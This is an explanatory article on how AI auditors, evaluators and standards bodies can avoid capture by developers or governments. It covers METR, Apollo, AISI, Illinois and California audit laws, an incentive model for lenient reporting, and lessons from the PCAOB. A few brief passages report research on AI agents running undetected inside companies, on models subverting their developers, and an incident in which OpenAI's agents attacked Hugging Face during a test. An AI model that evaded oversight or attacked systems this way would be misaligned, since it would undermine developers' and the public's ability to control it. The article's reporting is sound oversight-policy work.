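# How auditors, standards bodies and research organisations can stay independent of any one AI developer or government

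## Who checks AI developers from outside, and how they can be captured

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their own models for dangerous abilities and faulty behaviour. Outside organisations do a growing share of this checking. They test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, compare companies' safety claims with their internal records, write standards for acceptable practice and advise governments on what to require.

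The case for outside checks is that a developer has a conflict of interest when it judges its own model, since it loses money if it finds the model isn't safe enough to sell. Outsiders start without that conflict but can acquire one. Many need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, some take the developer's money, and those on a government's payroll depend on that government. Outsiders are independent when they keep these ties from influencing their results.

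### Five kinds of outside body

Evaluators test AI models for capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit that the former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes founded in 2022. In early 2026 it examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to learn whether AI agents could start running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly could do this on a small scale, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation.

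Auditors use non-public information to verify a developer's claims and practices against a standard. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, took on such work at OpenAI in November 2026. Six of its staff are to spend four months inside the company checking four claims, including the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers.

Standards bodies write the requirements that others use to judge products and companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, published a framework for managing AI risks in 2023. Public-interest research organisations study AI and its governance for decision-makers and the public. Researchers at one of them, GovAI, helped draft a proposal for how audits of frontier developers should work. Government institutes do technical work for a state. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI)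 tests leading models before their release. In April 2026 it published findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, six days after Anthropic announced the model.

One organisation can do several of these jobs. METR tests models and also reviews developers' own risk reports. Apollo Research runs evaluations and also sells a product for monitoring AI coding agents (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). Asking what an organisation is doing in a given case, and who could stop it, therefore makes more sense than sorting organisations by name.

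*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which GovAI staff helped to draft, defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a frontier developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification means confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. "Frontier" means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art. An expert who tests a chatbot through the same interface as any customer may find serious faults, but is not conducting an audit in this sense.

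By that definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist in December 2025. Most evaluators had no more access than the public, participation was voluntary, and the contracts were confidential. Brundage and colleagues did count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for how much confidence an audit can support. Staff of METR, Apollo and other assessment organisations were among the paper's many contributors, so part of the case for more auditing comes from people whose employers would do the auditing.

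### How small the sector is

METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, citing Business Insider, puts the number at around 35 by September 2026. Barnes blamed the slow growth on a shortage of talent, not money, and METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Apollo, which also had staff in London, had three people in its San Francisco office in May 2026 and hoped to have more than ten there by the end of the year.

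The AI Security Institute (AISI) is much bigger, and says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was to receive about $10 million in 2026.

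AI developers have far more money than AISI. Anthropic alone could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages $200 million a year, more than twice AISI's budget for 2025/26. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many employees gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

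The terms agreed so far suggest that evaluators have not gained bargaining power from their scarcity, even though a developer that wants a credible outside report has few of them to choose from. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine its Astra model before release, and got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation, at least 20 business days are often necessary. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

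### What counts as capture

An overseer is captured when it serves the party it oversees, or one dominant party, instead of the public. The idea comes from the study of regulation. In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that established firms welcome strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because the rules keep new competitors out. Later scholars extended the concept to firms that secure weak rules, or none.

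Capture requires both a bad outcome and a route of influence. A regulator that fails through its own incompetence has not been captured, and neither has one that a company persuades to adopt a rule that benefits the public. Developers know things about their models that nobody else knows, so an overseer that refused to listen to them would do its job badly. AISI's testers, for example, share the weaknesses they find with the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back. This close cooperation benefits the public, but it would become capture if AISI began to leave out findings to stay on good terms with the developer.

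The public interest is hard to define. In 2024, researchers asked AI policy experts what the regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve and collected 14 different goals, from preventing harm to legal certainty. Accusations of capture therefore often involve disagreements about policy. It is easier to observe whom an organisation depends on for funding, access and approval to publish. This dependence shows where capture could occur, but does not prove that it has.

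The dominant party can be a single developer. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider with access like an employee's, and pays it directly for the work. The two companies also run a joint business group. Accenture therefore has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic content, whatever its staff conclude.

The industry as a whole can capture an outside body without such a bond. An auditor with ten developers as clients can survive losing any one of them, yet it may still avoid findings that all ten would dislike. Taking income from more companies makes the auditor less dependent on each one but does little to reduce its dependence on the industry. The industry can also shape a standards body by sending more people to its meetings than anyone else can afford to send.

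A state can influence an outside body through budgets, appointments and secrecy. AISI has been largely shielded from developers' money, but a new British government decided in 2026 to disband DSIT, and members of the House of Lords sought assurances that the institute could keep up its momentum, as Computer Weekly reported. The decision put AISI's work in doubt without anyone having to attack its findings. A public body can also depend on both the state and industry. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, a public body separate from AISI, is to receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

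### What experts saw in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, provides early evidence of how AI companies influence US policy. It draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Three of the interviews were with experts in EU civil society and one was with an expert in Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer presented a table of possible channels of influence and asked for examples and for which channels mattered most in AI policy. Two of the researchers then sorted the transcripts independently.

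Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Interviewees described companies warning that regulation would make America lose a race with China, and publishing voluntary safety policies that then became the starting point for rules. Advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and academic capture, in which industry money and computing power steer research, in 10. Information management came up in nine; one example was OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The media came up in seven, as did the status of executives and engineers, whose views officials tend to adopt. Donations and gifts, which ethics rules address most directly, came up as important in only four.

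Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is the danger Stigler described. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

The interviews offer a few remarks about private overseers rather than a finding. One expert noted that auditors attend and speak at the same events as industry staff and may absorb their outlook. Others said that companies have more resources for standards work than other participants, and one suspected some companies of deliberately slowing that work.

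The numbers count experts who considered a channel important after seeing it on a list, so they don't measure how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random. Wei and colleagues studied only companies' harmful influence on US policy, not the benefits of industry participation or pressure from governments.

The study's interviews date from a time when no rules for general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU, and METR was the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. In 2026 legislators began to write audit requirements into law. That summer OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, and METR helped investigate. On 29 September executives of leading US companies signed a document at the White House that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent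 external auditor or evaluator. Two weeks later Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but judged the access narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

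These changes have moved agenda-setting from congressional hearings to audit contracts. In 2024, companies mainly had to persuade legislators. Where governments leave oversight to voluntary audits, the terms of the audit largely take the place of regulation. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the developers and their infrastructure partners as writing the rules.

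### When a lenient report pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem and can either report it plainly or play it down. A simple inequality, devised here as an illustration and much cruder than any real relationship, states when playing it down pays. It uses five quantities:

- V is the value to the auditor of future work with the developer and future access to its models.
- qL is the chance of keeping that work and access after a lenient report.
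- qH is the chance of keeping them after an honest report.
- d is the chance that someone detects the leniency.
- P is the penalty if they do, including fines, a lost licence and a damaged reputation.

An honest report is worth qH × V to the auditor. A lenient one is worth qL × V, minus the expected penalty, d × P. Leniency therefore pays when

**(qL − qH) × V > d × P**

In this softening condition, the left side is the business and access lost by being honest, and the right side is the expected punishment for being lenient.

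In an invented example, an auditor's future work and access are worth $10 million, with $8 million from fees and $2 million from access. The auditor has a 90% chance of keeping them after a lenient report and a 60% chance after an honest one. A lenient auditor has a 10% chance of being caught and penalised $5 million. An honest report therefore costs the auditor an expected $3 million (0.3 × $10 million), while a lenient one carries an expected penalty of only $0.5 million. The table changes one or two of these terms at a time, and all its numbers are also invented.

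| Remedy | Term changed | Cost of honesty | Expected penalty | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $3.0m | $0.5m | Yes |
| An outside body assigns the auditor | qL − qH falls from 0.3 to 0.03 | $0.3m | $0.5m | No |
| A pooled fund controls the fees | V falls from $10m to $2m | $0.6m | $0.5m | Yes, narrowly |
| A pooled fund, plus guaranteed access | V falls to zero | $0 | $0.5m | No |
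| Back-checks on a sample of audits | d rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | $3.0m | $2.0m | Yes |
| Heavier penalties | P rises from $5m to $20m | $3.0m | $2.0m | Yes |
| Back-checks and heavier penalties | d rises to 0.4, P to $20m | $3.0m | $8.0m | No |

Deterrence depends on the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the punishment. In this example, moderate fines are enough when combined with moderate use of back-checks, which are second inspections by someone independent. Back-checks alone would have to catch more than six in ten lenient reports, and even a huge fine would achieve nothing if nobody checked.

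The pooled fund, in which a separate body distributes money from several payers, fails narrowly for a different reason. It removes the developer's control over fees but not over access. METR, for example, takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but NPR reported that it has disclosed an incentive to keep relations with them cordial, because they give it access to non-public models and free use of their products. This kind of incentive keeps V above zero even when an evaluator is unpaid.

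Other remedies can be described in the same terms. A right to publish raises d, because outsiders can then check the reasoning. A safe harbour, a promise that good-faith testing will not lead to lawsuits or loss of access, raises qH. A cooling-off period between auditing a company and working for it lowers V for the individual auditor, who can no longer count on a job there soon afterwards. If other developers would shun an auditor that had embarrassed one of them, V includes its business with all of them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

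### What the inequality leaves out

The softening condition describes an auditor who knows the truth and decides whether to report it. Much bias involves no such decision, and a penalty cannot deter a bias that the auditor does not notice. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, AISI's chief technology officer led a team at OpenAI, and former participants in GovAI's programmes have gone to both Google DeepMind and AISI. These careers provide expertise that outsiders badly need, but they may also give overseers and developers the same sense of which risks are serious and which explanations are plausible. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute, which removed a financial interest, but selling a stake cannot remove a shared outlook.

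An honest auditor can also be wrong when the developer chooses the evidence. Despite their access, AISI's researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained. At the lower assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest, and the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. Raising P would not fix this, because it would punish auditors for missing facts they had no means of finding.

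Developers can weaken oversight before an audit begins by influencing the standard it uses. A developer that has helped write a weak requirement can pass a strict audit against it. One interviewee in the 2024 study thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into regulation, which would spare them new costs while forcing competitors up to the same level. The public could then be poorly protected even if every auditor reported accurately and back-checks found no leniency.

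Finally, a government may want mild findings about a national champion or harsh ones about a company it distrusts, and the inequality covers only the first case. The government may also appoint the auditor, fund the back-checks and set the penalty, which gives it control over every term in the inequality. Secrecy makes this worse, because the public has little chance of noticing if an unpublished finding was softened. AISI, for example, keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, often for good security reasons.

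## Legal duties to be audited, and the licensing of auditors

An audit that depends on a contract continues only as long as the developer wants it. The developer can refuse to start, allow only a few days for it just before a release, narrow the questions or let the agreement lapse. An outside organisation can reject poor terms, but then nobody outside the company examines the model. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

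Developers can put pressure on auditors without threatening them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). For METR, the pressure comes through access rather than fees.

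A developer with a legal duty to be audited can't go without an audit, but it can still replace a particular auditor unless the law also settles who does the work. The duty may even give the auditor a stronger incentive to be lenient. In the invented example of the softening condition, honesty cost the auditor an expected $3 million. If compulsory yearly audits doubled the value of the client, honesty would cost $6 million, while the expected penalty for leniency would stay at $0.5 million.

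Licensing raises the penalty for leniency because the state can end all of an auditor's client relationships by revoking its licence. If the auditor has five clients worth $10 million each and a 10% chance of being caught, leniency costs it an expected $5 million, which is more than the $3 million cost of honesty. This works only if the state is willing to revoke licences. If it did so in fewer than six out of ten detected cases, and imposed no other penalty, leniency would again be more profitable than honesty.

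By early December 2026, Illinois had enacted a legal duty to be audited and California had begun to build something close to a licensing system for auditors, but neither state had both for frontier developers.

### Illinois: a duty without a licence

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The Act covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company that first meets both criteria after that has 90 days before the duty applies.

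Each year the developer must hire a third-party auditor with "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the Act on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must cover ten matters, including the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, so the auditor judges it largely against its own promises.

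In the audit report, the auditor has to state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report also lists the people who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

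The developer redacts the report itself. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Officials who request the report are also entitled only to a redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain one. However, the audit provisions do not require a developer to provide it.

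A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and it is a much smaller share for the largest developers. An unfavourable audit does not by itself block a release. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that writes too favourable a report, so the right-hand side of the softening condition depends on reputation and general law.

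OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Stigler's theory gives a reason to be suspicious when established firms welcome regulation, but the revenue threshold spares most newcomers the cost of an audit. The Act more likely appealed to the two companies because it lets each developer write most of its own standard. It could also help developers avoid having to follow different rules in different states. If Illinois designates a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter audit requirements, a developer can comply with that instead.

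### California: credentials without a duty

An earlier California bill, which became SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, originally required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped the requirement to answer opponents' concerns and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also dropped audit requirements from bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care. The committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, quotes a possible reason from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups. They called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and wanted auditors to have certification, professional standards and legal liability.

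The companies' trade groups had a point, though it also served the companies' interests. Few people will train as auditors while nobody has to buy an audit, and legislators hesitate to require audits while there are few auditors. Illinois began by creating demand for audits, while California began with the supply of auditors, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026.

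AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered AI audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An evaluation that measures whether a model can help with hacking, without judging legal compliance, would probably fall outside the definition, as would an audit that a developer commissions only to comply with Illinois law.

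Registration under AB 1405 requires much less than a licence usually does. Auditors supply their contact details, any certifications, a description of their services in at most 500 words and an operating procedure that names the standards they use, but they do not take an examination. They must follow rules on conflicts of interest, keep their evidence for ten years and describe in each report any material gaps in what they could see. They give the report to the company they audited, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to send it to the state.

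Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removal, the auditor gets a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Accountants answer to the California Board of Accountancy instead. The law doesn't establish routine inspections, so detecting a lenient report depends mainly on someone complaining, and the people best placed to notice leniency work for the auditor or the developer.

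SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary credential. The agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO) if it has shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the criteria the agency must consider, including technical staff, management of conflicts and freedom from the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on its findings. It reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance and funding. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

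SB 813 states that no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. It offers a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Early versions of the bill offered far more. One would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified the model. A later version would instead have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Either reward would have given developers a strong reason to seek audits, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, since even an easily obtained certificate would have helped them greatly in court. By weakening the reward, legislators reduced both the demand for audits and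 the benefit of getting a lenient one.

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline. It must complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). A law firm's summary published by Mondaq (2026) gives 1 December for the registry work in its list of deadlines but 1 May in its main text. The ban on unregistered audits still begins on 1 January 2029, a year after the first Illinois audits fall due.

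California's SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). This requirement does not cover the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

### Proposals to join the two

Newsom's order also asked for recommendations on stronger measures, including having IVOs work on site at frontier developers and outside verification of the safety documents that companies already file (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). The Government Operations Agency responded on 18 November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it prepared with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts.

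*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a report that recommends that the state, instead of each company, set baseline standards. The report also recommends that companies undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to developers itself and adding a surcharge to audit fees.

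According to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, the state would also see the auditors' findings unredacted, and companies would bear the burden of proving that they complied. If a company could not prove this, a court could bar it from developing further models until it did. Under the Illinois Act, by contrast, a developer that fails an audit can pay its fine and carry on.

None of this is law. Legislators can propose bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. A law they pass in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028, Wiblin notes. An urgency measure would apply at once but needs two-thirds of both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only simple majorities and would take effect about three months after the session ended. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, and has welcomed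 the proposals on standards and independent verification. Funding may matter as much as votes, because the agency has to hire people who can tell a good auditor from a bad one.

A federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, combines the same elements. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in June 2026, which California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises in its analysis of SB 813. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke their licences. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted material and access to staff. The IVO would check compliance and judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate,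 a judgement the Illinois Act does not clearly require of its auditors. The Center would receive the results, publish them in aggregate and refer possible violations to the Attorney General.

In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, company executives pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators. The accord reflects the largely self-regulatory approach that they and President Trump endorsed that week. The pledge may spread the practice to companies that had avoided it, but a company can end its audits without breaking the law.

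The European Commission published the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models have binding duties under the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign, and following the Code is one way to show that they meet them. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate these models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a search finds no suitable evaluator. They send their safety reports to the Commission's AI Office, along with any available reports from the outside evaluators. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

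The Code makes an exception when evaluators are unavailable, so the small size of the sector again weakens a duty. The Code's eighth commitment also deals with assurance inside the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how a developer's own audit department could provide this assurance by reviewing anything from the validity of model tests to the board's oversight. Such a department can see more than most outsiders, but its staff depend on the company for their jobs, so it cannot replace an independent auditor.

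| Instrument | Who must undergo an audit | Who audits | Against what | Who sees the result | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act (law; audits from 2028) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500m revenue | A competent third party; no licence | The Act's framework rules and the developer's own framework | Developer in full; state and public with redactions | Fines of up to $1m, then $3m |
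| California AB 1405 and SB 813 (law) | No frontier developer | Registered auditors; IVOs as an optional higher tier | State law and recognised standards | The audited company | Auditor can lose registration or designation |
| California report (recommendations) | Large frontier developers | Licensed IVOs | Baseline standards that the state sets | State, unredacted | Court could halt further development; auditor can lose licence |
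| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Large frontier developers, twice a year | Federally licensed IVOs | The Act, and the adequacy of the developer's framework | Federal Center; public in aggregate | Referral to the Attorney General; auditor can lose licence |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, linked to binding law) | Signatories with the most capable models | Qualified independent evaluators, if available | The Code's rules on systemic risk | AI Office | Possible fines under the AI Act |

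### Who will do the Illinois audits?

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that name refers to a detailed body of rules, but frontier AI auditing has only drafts and voluntary standards. No board admits frontier AI auditors to the profession or expels them from it.

James and Chase Malackowski describe the difficulty in The Korea Times. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a set of controls, but they still have to build knowledge of frontier models into that method. Specialist evaluators have the technical knowledge, but mostly test models and do not certify compliance. The Malackowskis founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would gain from a new profession. They also overstate one obstacle when they write that the Act forbids auditors to have research relationships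 with developers. The Act forbids financial interests, which would not obviously include a research partnership without money or shares.

The vague wording makes it easier for a developer that dislikes one auditor's demanding reading of "best practices" to find another with a more lenient reading, and both auditors can claim to comply with the Act. A court could eventually find an auditor incompetent, but the developer would be the defendant because the Act penalises only developers. Illinois could amend the Act to accept only auditors with California's IVO credential, but the first IVOs would have little time to build a track record before 2028.

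Credentials mainly control who enters the profession. Inspection is needed to find out whether an auditor with good credentials did a poor job on a particular audit, and financial auditing has more than twenty years of experience with such inspections.

### Enron and the board that inspects auditors

Before 2002, American accounting firms largely policed themselves, reviewing one another's work. The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits, and the telecommunications company WorldCom followed in 2002. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million from other services. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents related to Enron, and the firm fell apart before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. As the Cato Institute recounts, the scandals showed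 that self-regulation had failed to detect or prevent massive fraud.

Andersen's collapse suggests that reputation alone may not keep auditors honest. The firm had an old and valuable name, but the prospect of losing everything did not prevent the audit failure. The threat of ruin deters little if the partner who keeps the client gains personally while the whole firm bears the risk.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a non-profit corporation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises it. An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. Inspectors visit a firm every year if it has more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years otherwise. They choose a sample of audits,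 often risky ones, and check whether the evidence in the auditors' files supports the opinion.

The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, bar people from the profession and revoke a firm's registration. The 2002 Act allowed fines of up to $15 million for a firm's knowing or reckless violations, and inflation adjustments have since raised the limit. Most of the board's funding comes from a levy on listed companies, in proportion to their market value, so an audit firm cannot punish its inspectors by withholding payment. The SEC appoints the five full-time board members and approves the board's budget and rules. Exactly two of the members must be or have been certified public accountants.

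### Whether inspections improve audits

Foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States fall under the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, but some governments, including China's, long refused to let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares the foreign auditors that inspectors could reach with those they could not. This is a better test than simply comparing inspected and uninspected firms, since firms that audit listed companies differ from those that don't. The auditors within reach more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

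In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox compared inspection results across American audit firms and over time, controlling for fixed differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. When inspectors found faults in a larger share of a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions about clients' controls. It did so for clients whose accounts contained misstatements, which suggests that its auditors had become more accurate, not just harsher. The firm's fees also rose.

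*The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors, each with fewer than 100 listed clients, left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. Those that left had worse review and inspection records than those that stayed. The departed auditors' former clients were more likely to receive a warning about their survival from their new auditor. Registration and inspection seem to have driven out weak auditors, although the study covers the reforms as a whole and cannot separate out the PCAOB's effect.

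There are so few AI auditors that a similar exodus, even of a few firms, could leave developers with almost no choice of auditor. A licensing regime that required the same paperwork as financial auditing might drive out small specialist groups and leave the large accounting firms, which have the compliance staff but less technical knowledge.

Less encouragingly, Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010) that companies did not appear to treat the PCAOB's inspection reports as useful signals of audit quality. This may be partly because the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Even if clients don't use the reports to choose auditors, inspections can still improve audits through pressure from the regulator.

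The faults have also persisted through two decades of inspections. According to the PCAOB's staff, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so these figures overstate the failure rate across all audits, but they are still too high for poor audits to be rare. Stricter inspection could account for part of the rise.

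Auditors can also cheat on inspections. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that included altering past audit work after obtaining stolen information about which audits the PCAOB would inspect. An auditor that knows which audits will be inspected can alter those files beforehand, so the inspection reveals little about the quality of its original work.

Together, the studies suggest that inspection makes auditors more willing to report bad news. They measure audit quality through warnings, adverse opinions and patterns in accounts, because nobody can observe it directly. They also come from a field with settled standards and many companies to compare, so the size of any benefit in AI is unknown.

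### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for frontier AI. It would be a non-profit, which could pay more than a government agency and so compete for scarce experts. A government would give final approval to its standards.

| | PCAOB | Proposed AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Firms register before auditing listed companies | The body accredits auditors |
| Inspection | Every year for the largest firms, at least every three years for others | Method still open; a second auditor could repeat an audit with equivalent access |
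| Sanctions | Fines, bans on individuals, loss of registration | Fines or referral for enforcement, loss of accreditation |
| Money | Mostly a levy on listed companies | Diverse sources, so far unspecified |
| Board | Five members whom the SEC appoints, two of them accountants | Significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries; several governments could appoint and remove members |

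Repeating an audit is a demanding form of back-check, but it might be affordable in frontier AI because there are so few developers. If eight developers each had one audit a year, repeating two at random would give each audit a one-in-four chance of being checked. For the invented auditor with $50 million of business at stake, a 6% chance of detection would be enough to make leniency unprofitable, provided that it always lost its licence when caught.

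The second auditor would need the developer's cooperation, however. In accounting, PCAOB inspectors work mainly from the auditor's files, but the Illinois Act lets an AI developer restrict an auditor's note-taking and forbid the auditor to copy, retain or remove material. These restrictions can protect confidential information about a model, but they could also leave an inspector with almost nothing to inspect. A law that creates an auditor of auditors must therefore require developers to preserve the evidence and show it to the inspectors too. California's rule that auditors keep the documentation behind their results for ten years would help, but it does not specify what happens when a developer refuses to let the evidence leave its premises.

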